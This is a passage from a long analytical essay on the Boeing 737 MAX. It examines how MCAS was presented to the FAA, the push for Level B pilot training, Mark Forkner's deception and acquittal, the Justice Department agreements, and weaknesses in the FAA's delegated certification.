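Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a letter to Congress in September 2020, it pointed out that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. It added that the 2013 discussion ended with a decision to keep the name. The House committee accepts much of this. It agrees that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system and that some of what Boeing gave the FAA called it new. Southwest also learned of MCAS in July 2014, from two slides of a 75-page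 presentation.

Boeing did not conceal that MCAS existed, but in the 2013 emails employees openly preferred one accurate description, "speed trim", to another because they expected it to attract less scrutiny and less training. No senior officials attended the meeting, which limits what it proves about Boeing as a whole, though Boeing's chief executive was still calling MCAS an extension of speed trim after both crashes.

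The description probably worked as intended. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted by the House committee, found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore did not make it an area of emphasis. Indonesia's investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of speed trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly.

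Boeing also dropped a cockpit light for MCAS. A November 2012 design memo shows a mock-up of the light, which would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing later moved this warning to the existing speed trim light. A separate light would have shown every MAX pilot that the aircraft had a system called MCAS, though it would not have helped on the accident flights, where MCAS did activate.

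### The FAA's doubts about Level B

For most of the programme, the FAA's training specialists were sceptical of Boeing's plan. They worked in the Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, which ran the Flight Standardization Board for the MAX. In May 2015 the group's manager told the FAA's head of flight standards in writing that the group disagreed with Boeing's intention to train pilots without a simulator. He complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training.

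The memo listed six systems that might need more than Level B training. The group thought pilots would need a full flight simulator for Direct Lift Control, one of the new flight-control features, and, at least for takeoff and landing credit, for the Landing Attitude Modifier. It thought a new bank-angle warning might need one too. MCAS was not on the list. Boeing had not yet extended it to low speeds, and had described it as an addition to a familiar system.

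Forkner told a colleague in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". In November 2015 he wrote that failing to get Level B for the roll alerting system, which included the bank-angle warning, would be a "planet-killer for the MAX". He expected to need support from the highest levels of Boeing to negotiate with the FAA.

The FAA was also concerned more broadly that the cockpit changes, even if each was small, might together require simulator training. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* (2019) describes the exchange, drawing on the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Boeing replied that there was "no precedent" for such a demand in earlier certifications of derivative models, and the FAA accepted this.

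This was a poor answer to the FAA's question, because past practice might show that Boeing was entitled to expect Level B, but not whether an NG pilot could safely fly this aircraft after a computer course. Past practice also becomes weaker evidence with every new version, because the differences accumulate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a similar weakness in the rules for derivative aircraft, which dealt well with individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

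The FAA eventually decided that Boeing had resolved its concerns about the six systems. It did not require simulator training for any of them.

### Removing MCAS from the manual

The leaders of the MAX programme approved the low-speed redesign of MCAS at 8:00 on 30 March 2016, according to the House committee's timeline. At 11:16 Forkner emailed an FAA official in the Seattle group, asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning pilots would not notice it, and said that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

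That was a fair description of the version Boeing had just replaced. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed to the request. Congressional staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign that morning, a question that later mattered in a criminal case. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought he should have been told, but neither was certain that anyone had told him. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the NG and the MAX.

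Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the omission before Congress in October 2019. He said the manual should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, and adding details of every system would make it less useful. This is a reasonable principle for a manual, and 737 pilots had already learned the runaway stabilizer procedure, which would stop MCAS.

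But the hazard rating depended on pilots recognising a stabilizer runaway. Boeing's engineering notes on MCAS made one of their findings on runaways conditional on "pilot training to recognize the runaway". A pilot who knows that MCAS exists, and that it stops and starts again, is more likely to recognise the problem than one who has to work this out in the air. By removing MCAS from the manual, Boeing made its engineers' assumption less likely to hold. The engineers had no obvious reason to revisit it, since a different group handled the manual.

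Boeing held to its position after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019, less than six weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, it wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals remained valid. It argued for Level A training on MCAS, which pilots could complete by reading.

### The Level B decision

The Flight Standardization Board flew its evaluation in 2016, and on 17 August the FAA told Boeing it had provisionally settled on Level B training. The FAA's training specialists still believed MCAS was the limited function Boeing had first described. They learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee says knowing about it may have changed their assessment.

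Forkner had emailed the result to 40 colleagues the day before, with five exclamation marks in the subject line. One asked whether a pilot who had been away from the NG for 30 years could still jump into a MAX. Forkner replied that the regulators had identified no special requirements for recent experience and no formal checks. A month later, Boeing gave his team a service award for helping to develop the Level B training.

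Airlines and regulators outside the United States could still ask for simulator training, and Forkner worked to stop them. In March 2017 he told a colleague that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. That June he complained in a message that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, perhaps "because of their own stupidity". In emails that week, he told an airline, its name redacted by Boeing, that there was "absolutely no reason" for its pilots to use a MAX simulator. The House committee found that he talked one airline out of the requirement. The dates suggest that it was Lion Air, whose flight 610 crashed sixteen months later.

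In another message, Forkner boasted that this work saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Leverkuhn and Teal said they had not known about his messages or his pressure on airlines. Boeing apologised for the messages in January 2020, the same month it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

Both executives maintained that Level B was about safety. Leverkuhn gave the example of a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two aircraft handle alike, the pilot doesn't have to keep remembering which one it is. Teal called the cost of differences training minor. They have a point about handling, and similar handling was one reason for having MCAS. But MCAS also introduced a failure that the NG did not have, so pilots could not bring experience of it from the NG.

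Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with automation, told Congress in December 2019 that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in a simulator. A simulator requirement in 2016 might not have given them that experience, because the FAA's list of concerns did not include MCAS. A session built around that list could have covered the landing features and the bank-angle warning but left out MCAS. Boeing's promise to the airlines ruled out simulator training, but Boeing could still have used a Level B course to explain what MCAS does, how it repeats and which switches stop it. This would have added perhaps a few minutes at a computer.

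## Did Boeing understate the hazard on purpose?

No public evidence proves that Boeing rated the MCAS hazard low so that pilots would not need simulator training, though popular accounts often claim this. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training, and it has admitted that two of its pilots deceived the FAA officials who set the training. But that deception concerned the speeds at which MCAS could operate, and it began in November 2016, four years after Boeing first rated the hazard and about eight months after it decided to keep the rating.

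### The motive

Boeing conceded the motive in the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* it signed with the US Department of Justice in January 2021. Under the agreement, prosecutors filed a criminal charge but promised to drop it if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing accepted that one of its objectives in designing the MAX was a training requirement no higher than Level B, principally because this would save its customers significant money.

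Federal sentencing rules can base a fine on what the offender gained. In the agreement, prosecutors set Boeing's gain at $243.6 million, based on Boeing's own assessment of what full-flight simulator training for the MAX would have cost. The House committee's estimate is higher, at nearly $400 million for Southwest alone, but the agreement doesn't break its figure down, so it is unclear whether the $243.6 million includes compensation to airlines.

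Boeing's technical pilots felt this pressure personally. In November 2014, one of them wrote to Mark Forkner that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise Level B. A month later, Forkner worried that he would be blamed if Boeing lost it, and imagined people at the company saying he had cost it "tens of millions of dollars".

All this shows that Boeing wanted Level B training, which is not quite the same as wanting a low hazard rating. The NTSB notes that hazard classifications influence training requirements. But a higher rating would have affected the design more directly, because a single sensor would probably no longer have been enough. Avoiding a redesign would therefore have been a more immediate reason for an engineer to keep the rating down than avoiding simulator training.

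### What Boeing admitted

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose specialists decided what training pilots needed. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. The department identifies the two only by number, but the first pilot's job and emails match Forkner's.

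In June 2015 Forkner and other employees told the training officials that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended MCAS down to Mach 0.2, about 245 kilometres per hour near the ground, so it could activate across nearly the whole speed range of the aircraft, including takeoff and landing speeds. The training officials did not know this when they provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016. Forkner understood that the decision was provisional and told colleagues that it assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".

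On 10 November 2016, while discussing a possible change to a different part of the flight controls, he warned colleagues that telling the regulators about a new difference between the two models would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. Five days later, while flying the MAX in a simulator, he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He messaged the other technical pilot that MCAS was active down to Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant in the sim on me". He added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

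Around that time, Forkner asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could activate outside the high-speed turn and suggested specialists who could tell him more. When an FAA training official asked about the simulator flight, Forkner did not mention what he had learned. On 17 November the FAA sent Boeing a draft of its training report. Five days later Boeing returned the draft, in which Forkner had deleted a reference to MCAS on the grounds that it was "outside normal operating envelope". He asked for the deletion again in January 2017. The report the FAA published that July specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

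The agreement dates the conspiracy from November 2016. Forkner had first asked to remove MCAS from the manual that March, but according to prosecutors he learned of the wider range only later, in the simulator. On their account, his early statements to the FAA were wrong but not dishonest, and the fraud was failing to correct them once he knew and relying on them again to get MCAS deleted.

Boeing did not admit to concealing the wider range from the FAA's certification engineers. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees told those engineers about it. The agreement does not mention the hazard rating, the reliance on one sensor, the simulator tests of MCAS failures or the assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, so it does not prove that Boeing falsified the hazard rating.

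Its silence on the rating does not prove that Boeing was honest either. Prosecutors and Boeing negotiated the text, and a version that blamed two of its pilots suited the company. It describes the misconduct as neither pervasive nor facilitated by senior management. In their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), victims' families told the court that the agreed facts were too limited and asked the judge to consider many more. The claim that Boeing told the certification engineers also needs qualifying. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had left the low-speed extension out of its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment. Boeing may have told the engineers in some other way, but they would then have had no updated safety analysis to check.

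There is strong evidence, including messages written at the time, that Boeing staff withheld information from the training officials, and Boeing has agreed not to contradict that account. Whether Forkner committed a crime is a separate question, and a jury acquitted him.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

The 2021 agreement protected Boeing but not individuals, and prosecutors later indicted Forkner. He pleaded not guilty to the four fraud charges he faced at trial, according to AVweb's *Boeing Technical Pilot's Trial Under Way*. Prosecutors argued that he had intentionally misled the FAA so that pilots would not need extensive retraining. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him in March 2022.

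Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. HeraldNet's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that the lawyers called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame after the crashes.

Forkner's own messages support the defence for the months before the simulator flight, since he would have had little reason to be shocked by the redesign if he had already known about it. They support it less for the period afterwards, when he asked the FAA twice more to delete MCAS, though they still leave some doubt about how much he understood. He wrote that the explanation for what he had seen was what a simulator engineer "thinks is happening". Boeing admitted that a senior engineer confirmed it, but Forkner was not bound by that admission, because the agreement explicitly left employees free to contradict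 Boeing's admissions in their own criminal cases.

The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove the charges against Forkner beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish that the FAA received accurate information, and nobody disputes that the training officials misunderstood MCAS. The jury also did not have to decide whether the engineers had rated the hazard honestly. If anything, the defence argument counts against a coordinated plan, because a company conspiring to hide the danger of MCAS would probably have told the man dealing with the training officials.

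### The case against Boeing

The three-year agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. On 14 May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing had promised a programme to prevent fraud against regulators and customers, but prosecutors found that it had not extended the programme far enough into manufacturing and quality control. These grounds, set out in the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), do not concern MCAS.

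One example was out-of-sequence work, in which assembly staff go back to a step they missed. This raises the risk of defects, and staff may have to remove and refit parts. Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 found that such work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Prosecutors said that senior executives still prioritized keeping aircraft moving through the factories. Boeing relies on its factory records when it certifies to the FAA that each finished aircraft is airworthy, so the breach concerned another kind of self-assessment, but it is not evidence of how Boeing rated MCAS.

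In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw the case in Texas, rejected the deal and told the two sides to resume negotiations. On 29 May 2025 they signed a new agreement that required no guilty plea. Prosecutors said a jury might acquit Boeing entirely if the case went to trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

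| Payment or commitment | January 2021 | Added in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No sum set | At least $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

The 2025 money for families comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people killed. The two fines together equal the legal maximum for the offence.

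O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Reuters, carried by Newsmax as *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), but held that he had no authority to block it. Victims' families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026, and Curley reported in May that it had refused to rehear the case (*5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

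Boeing therefore has no conviction for the MAX fraud, but in the 2025 agreement it again admitted that the facts were true and that they amounted to a crime.

O'Connor had earlier called Boeing's offence possibly the deadliest corporate crime in US history. The offence was the deception of the training officials, not the engineering of the plane, and it was linked to the deaths through pilot training. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, explains the reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026): if Boeing had been open with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. The House committee said only that the training officials might have reached a different assessment.

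The Polish airline LOT sued Boeing for fraud over its losses while the MAX was grounded, and lost before a civil jury in Seattle on 22 May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026). Boeing acknowledged at the trial that its technical pilots had withheld information from the FAA, according to Exlitem's *Boeing beats LOT Polish Airlines in historic 737 MAX trial*, but it denied defrauding LOT. The verdict concerned what Boeing had told one customer, so it does not settle whether the hazard rating was honest.

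### Did the engineers lower the rating to avoid training?

Boeing admitted to deception by employees other than those who rated the hazard, so a case against the raters needs other evidence, and there is some. Boeing had signed the Southwest contract before it first rated MCAS, so the motive already existed. In June 2013 employees openly chose a description of MCAS that they expected to lead to less scrutiny and less training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also points to a 2012 simulation of an MCAS failure in which a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

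That test is the most troubling item because Boeing had a result that contradicted its rating, at least for a slow pilot. Whether the result should have changed the rating depends on how slow a pilot the assessment had to allow for. Boeing, like other manufacturers, assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. An engineer could have trusted that assumption and set the ten-second result aside in good faith, or used it as an excuse for a low rating.

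The NTSB's findings suggest that Boeing acted in good faith. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same pilot assumptions for flight controls on all its models, so it did not invent them to help MCAS. Some of their wording comes almost directly from the FAA's regulation on automatic flight controls, which requires that a pilot can initially counter a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". In October 2012, shortly before Boeing completed its first rating, the FAA reissued the flight test guide behind the assumption that pilots would trim promptly.

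The NTSB examined Boeing's methods, not its motives, and its statement about other models came from Boeing. A company can also apply a standard assumption in a case where its engineers have reason to doubt it. Still, the NTSB's account weakens the argument that the engineers must have cheated, because an honest engineer following the usual method would have reached the same rating.

The House committee's majority staff are much harsher about Boeing, but they do not claim that the engineers falsified the rating. They blame the crashes on "faulty technical assumptions" by the engineers, a lack of transparency by management and very poor oversight by the FAA. They also note that both Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant with the rules, and conclude that the rules themselves must be flawed.

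Two facts also fit a mistake better than a deliberate understatement. Boeing rated the same malfunction as hazardous outside the normal flight envelope, which would be odd if its engineers were trying to make MCAS look harmless, although the higher rating did not force a design change. Boeing also left out an inexpensive safeguard, a comparison between the two angle-of-attack sensors. An engineer who knew that a false reading could bring down the aircraft would have had good reason to propose this check, which would not obviously have required simulator training.

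An honest organisation could have produced the same rating under pressure. In his email of 10 November 2016, Forkner wrote that the MAX programme had directed its staff not to create any differences from the previous model. Such a directive can affect engineers' judgment without anyone falsifying anything. When a late change to MCAS came up during flight testing, a rating was already on file. New simulator tests would have taken time and might have exposed an unwanted difference. The argument that the old high-speed tests still covered the worst case was partly right, which made it easy to accept.

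Knowledge of MCAS was also divided, so few people, if any, could see the whole danger. The engineers who extended MCAS knew its new speed range, but the technical pilots who dealt with the training officials found out only by chance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that even the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The FAA was similarly split, and Boeing told only the agency's certification side about the wider speed range.

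Most of the steps, such as keeping the old sensors and extending existing software, were small enough to seem reasonable. Seeing the full hazard required considering these decisions together and asking what would happen if one sensor failed just after takeoff. Boeing had no reliable process for asking that question after each change.

Pressure and divided knowledge exist in every large company, so this explanation can excuse almost any bad decision. It can also hide wilful blindness. An engineer might not ask for a full test at 2.5 degrees because they suspect it would go badly, which is neither a lie nor an honest mistake.

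The 2012 rating, for a much weaker MCAS, was probably an honest misjudgment. Keeping that rating in 2016 is harder to defend, because Boeing apparently never had pilots fly a failure at the new low-speed limit. Boeing may have been wilfully blind at that point, but no public evidence shows that it kept the rating because of concern about training. If the engineers believed the rating, a law against deceiving regulators would not have stopped them from keeping it. Nor would such a law stop an AI developer whose staff sincerely believe that a dangerous model is below the threshold.

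### Which documents would settle the question

A deliberate understatement and an honest mistake should leave different traces in Boeing's internal records.

| Record | If staff lowered the rating on purpose | If staff misjudged the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the hazard assessment | A higher rating in an early draft, reduced after someone raised training or cost | "Major" from the start, with the usual assumptions |
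| Ratings of similar failures on other Boeing models | More lenient treatment for MCAS | The same treatment for all |
| Analysis behind the 2016 decision | Bad results left out, or requests for tests refused because of Level B | A brief analysis that concentrates on high speed |
| Discussion of the ten-second test | An agreement to keep the result quiet | An explanation that pilots would normally react sooner |
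| Messages between the engineers and the training team | References to Level B in discussions of the rating | Little contact about the rating |

The drafts would be the best evidence, because they would show whether anyone changed the rating and what reason they gave. Wilful blindness would be harder to detect, because the only evidence might be that Boeing did not run an expected test, unless someone had written down why.

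The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted about two dozen official interviews. Yet no investigation has published a message in which an engineer lowers the hazard rating to protect Level B. The closest is the June 2013 email about calling MCAS a new function, which concerns how to describe the system, not how dangerous it was. The lack of such a message is evidence against a deliberate plan, but it isn't decisive, because people who bias a judgment seldom say so in writing.

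Lawsuits may reveal more of the record. In LOT's case, a 2023 court order dealt with requests for records on the design, testing and certification of MCAS, as well as Forkner's files and material from board meetings, according to AVweb's *LOT-Boeing 737 MAX Trial Opens In Seattle*. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air, which are pursuing a similar claim, have asked a federal judge to order a former Boeing executive to testify about what the company's top leaders learned while the MAX was in development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. Such testimony could show how much of the pressure came from those leaders, but drafts of the hazard assessment would be better evidence of why the engineers chose "major".

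## Why did delegated certification miss the error, and what changed afterwards?

When engineers believe their own mistaken hazard rating, someone outside the team has to catch the error. On the MAX this was the FAA's job, but by the end of the programme the agency had delegated most of the checking, including review of the MCAS documents, to Boeing employees. Some of these employees knew of test results that cast doubt on the rating, but no rule required them to tell the FAA. The agency also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not include MCAS. Congress and the FAA have since tightened the rules for certifying designs. Most of the public evidence on whether this has worked concerns Boeing's factories, and there is little on hazard ratings.

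### Who the representatives worked for

Aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years, because it has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft and the manufacturer's staff know the design better. Under the older American system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

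The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization in 2005, and it took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, and an experienced company can choose its own representatives with little FAA involvement. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing appointed and supervised about 1,500 representatives.

Boeing managers and advisers stood between individual representatives and the FAA, and passed on what they thought the agency needed. This was partly because the FAA wanted its specialists to receive fewer enquiries from representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in findings that the House committee quotes, objected that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clarify a technical method of compliance, not to raise a concern.

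A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would have made. That threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the FAA seldom removed anyone and in one case took more than three years to act on its concerns about a representative's work. The representatives' loss of regular contact with the FAA was probably the more important change.

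The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood items and keep new or safety-critical ones. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress in 2019 that "this is not self-certification" because the FAA "retains strict oversight authority" (Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*). He was right about the law, since the FAA still issues the certificate and answers for it, but in practice the agency can oversee the risky parts of a design only if it knows which parts are risky.

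### How much of the MAX did Boeing certify?

The FAA kept most of the certification work at first, delegating 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These counts come from a timeline of the MAX's certification by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which is also the source of the House committee's counts.

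| What the figure covers | Number delegated | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|
| MAX certification tasks in 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32% |
| MAX certification plans at the start, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review | No count published | About 40% |
| MAX certification tasks in November 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87% |
| Certification activities of four US manufacturers in 2018 | No count published | About 94% |

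The inspector general's counts do not support the popular claim that Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work on the MAX. The nearest figure, 94 per cent, combines four manufacturers and dates from the year after the FAA approved the aircraft. A share of tasks is also a crude measure, because it counts a minor cabin fitting the same as the flight controls.

By 2016, the certification tasks delegated to Boeing included the plans for the flight controls and the stabilizer, which contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA had originally kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing.

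A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that a system meets the rules. The FAA delegated acceptance of these plans to Boeing's representatives, who could then approve the method of checking as well as the result. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think the FAA commonly delegated this task, though it did not study every other manufacturer.

### What each FAA office knew

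Only some FAA staff learned of the March 2016 redesign at the time. FAA test pilots in the Seattle certification office knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, because the change affected test flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. The Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office had delegated certification of MCAS to the Boeing representatives it supervised. Boeing neither updated the certification plans nor notified the office, whose staff, like the training specialists, learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee found that no central authority at the FAA oversaw the whole certification, so nobody was responsible for combining what each office knew.

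Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its significance, according to the inspector general's second report on the MAX, which Gates (2021) quotes at length in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Boeing can therefore truthfully say that it told the FAA, even though FAA engineers did not understand MCAS until after the first crash.

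The same report describes a more basic weakness. When a manufacturer updates an older model, the FAA relies on it to identify the significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. A company that underestimates a hazard will also tend to tell its regulator that the system needs little attention. The FAA was therefore least likely to give extra scrutiny to the systems whose danger Boeing had underestimated.

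Reading Boeing's submitted safety assessment more closely might not have helped the FAA much, because it left out key assumptions about pilot reactions on which the rating depended. One of Boeing's own representatives had noticed a similar problem with the company's test plans. In February 2016, the representative wrote that some Boeing groups described their plans in detail and others gave no detail, so there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)".

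The FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Its staff concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it might affect other systems. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March, when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed. They never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

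This episode suggests that FAA engineers could find the gap once they looked. But they knew where to look because of a crash, and in 2016 they would have had to pick MCAS out of dozens of changes.

### Too few engineers

The FAA's Boeing office was small for its task. Investigators give slightly different counts.

| Investigation | Staff in the FAA's Boeing office | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | 45 | 24, of whom 6 were senior |
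| Inspector general, 2020 | 42 | 23 |
| Inspector general, 2021 | 47 | 25, including technical project managers |

By any of these counts, Boeing had at least 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. The FAA engineers also had to certify the items that the agency had kept while supervising Boeing's work on the rest. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers with little airworthiness experience.

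The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this shortage may have left too few specialists on the MAX. It also noted that the FAA had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. This was a particular handicap with MCAS, because the hazard rating was mostly a prediction about how pilots would respond.

The inspector general had been warning about the delegation system for years. An audit published in late 2011 found that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the new rules on delegation, and that some offices did not track representatives who performed poorly. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA could not reliably work out how many staff it needed. FAA inspectors often found paperwork errors when they should have been looking for faults that could disable a critical system.

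Three unions representing FAA staff and other aviation workers made a more direct prediction in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. The FAA was planning to move engineers from early checks to audits after certification. The unions warned that these audits would probably miss unsafe features, and that the aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then. They also thought it was against human nature to expect a company under heavy financial pressure to always judge its own compliance correctly. The unions had an interest in keeping work inside the agency, but their description fits what happened with MCAS fairly well.

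More engineers would have helped only if they had time to review the hazard rating. Gates reports that the inspector general found the Boeing office had a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". Under that pressure, even an experienced engineer would have needed a good reason to question the rating of a system that Boeing described as a small extension of an old one.

### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

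The representatives were supposed to make up for the FAA's small staff by observing work at Boeing and reporting back. The House committee identified several occasions when representatives knew something important about the MAX but the FAA did not hear of it.

In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. A representative asked what repeated activations would mean for airline pilots. Boeing reviewed the question, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and made minor adjustments. On another occasion, a representative asked how MCAS would behave with false angle-of-attack data, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Nobody reported either concern to the FAA.

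Together, the two questions describe both accidents. The committee's account implies that the sensor question came up during development. If so, Boeing's staff had identified both parts of the danger before any passenger flew on a MAX. An FAA engineer who heard both questions might have asked for a test that combined them.

Several representatives also knew about the ten-second simulator test of 2012, but none of them told the FAA between 2015 and 2018. In 2017, a representative knew that the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing kept delivering these aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers.

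The broken alert departed from the approved design, so Boeing should have fixed it regardless of its effect on safety. The other cases reveal more about how the representatives understood their job. The committee found that the representatives had no duty to report a worrying test result as long as the aircraft met the rules. If a finding did not violate a requirement, they treated the matter as closed.

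That approach works only where the rules cover every serious danger. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, pointed out that the rules are less likely to do so as aircraft systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways. An aircraft can then comply with every rule and still be unsafe. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the MAX.

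Fear may also have kept some representatives quiet. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who led the MAX programme, knew of the survey but told congressional staff they did not consider pressure a significant problem. The inspector general later cited documented cases of Boeing managers pushing representatives to approve work "without sufficient time to perform a review".

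There is less evidence that pressure explains the silence about MCAS. The survey was not specifically about MCAS, and the House committee attributes the unreported findings to the lack of any duty to report them. Pressure and the narrow view of the job probably reinforced each other, since a representative who felt unwelcome raising problems could decide that doing so was not part of the job.

The FAA already knew that Boeing's representatives did not always put the agency first. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing over various aircraft. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it did not improve. The FAA also required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation unit to stop advocating for the company. In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalties, partly because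 some managers had not given enough priority to complying with its rules. Boeing, whose gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, paid a further $1.2 million to settle two cases that included allegations of interference with representatives.

### Is delegation itself the problem?

Investigators disagree about how much delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that delegating a large share of the work "does not in itself compromise safety", as long as the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly. In its view, the problem with the MAX was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing had checked it properly. This defence of delegation is limited, because Hart told the FAA that the panel's recommendations did not address whether the delegation system was desirable in general.

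Critics think the conflict of interest is too strong for oversight to correct. "The fundamental concept of allowing a for-profit company to regulate itself is flawed," according to a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. The writer accepts that profit motivates good work but wants firm limits on it, and names Boeing, Volkswagen and BP as companies whose greed went unchecked.

The excellent safety record that supporters of delegation can cite only partly reflects the present system, which took full effect in 2009. US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, but many of the aircraft flying in those years were older designs that the FAA had certified before the system took full effect. The FAA certified the Boeing 787, in 2011, and the MAX under the present system, and later grounded both.

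The 787 shows why the panel's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Its lithium batteries catch fire more easily than older types. According to G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to Congress in 2019, an agency engineer proposed enclosing them in a steel container. FAA managers did not back the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who found that the batteries complied without one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a container. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment, and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review.

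When the FAA began delegating MAX tasks, it had a recent example, the 787, of a manufacturer understating a hazard. An FAA engineer apparently saw the 787 danger in time, so a lack of staff does not explain the outcome in that case.

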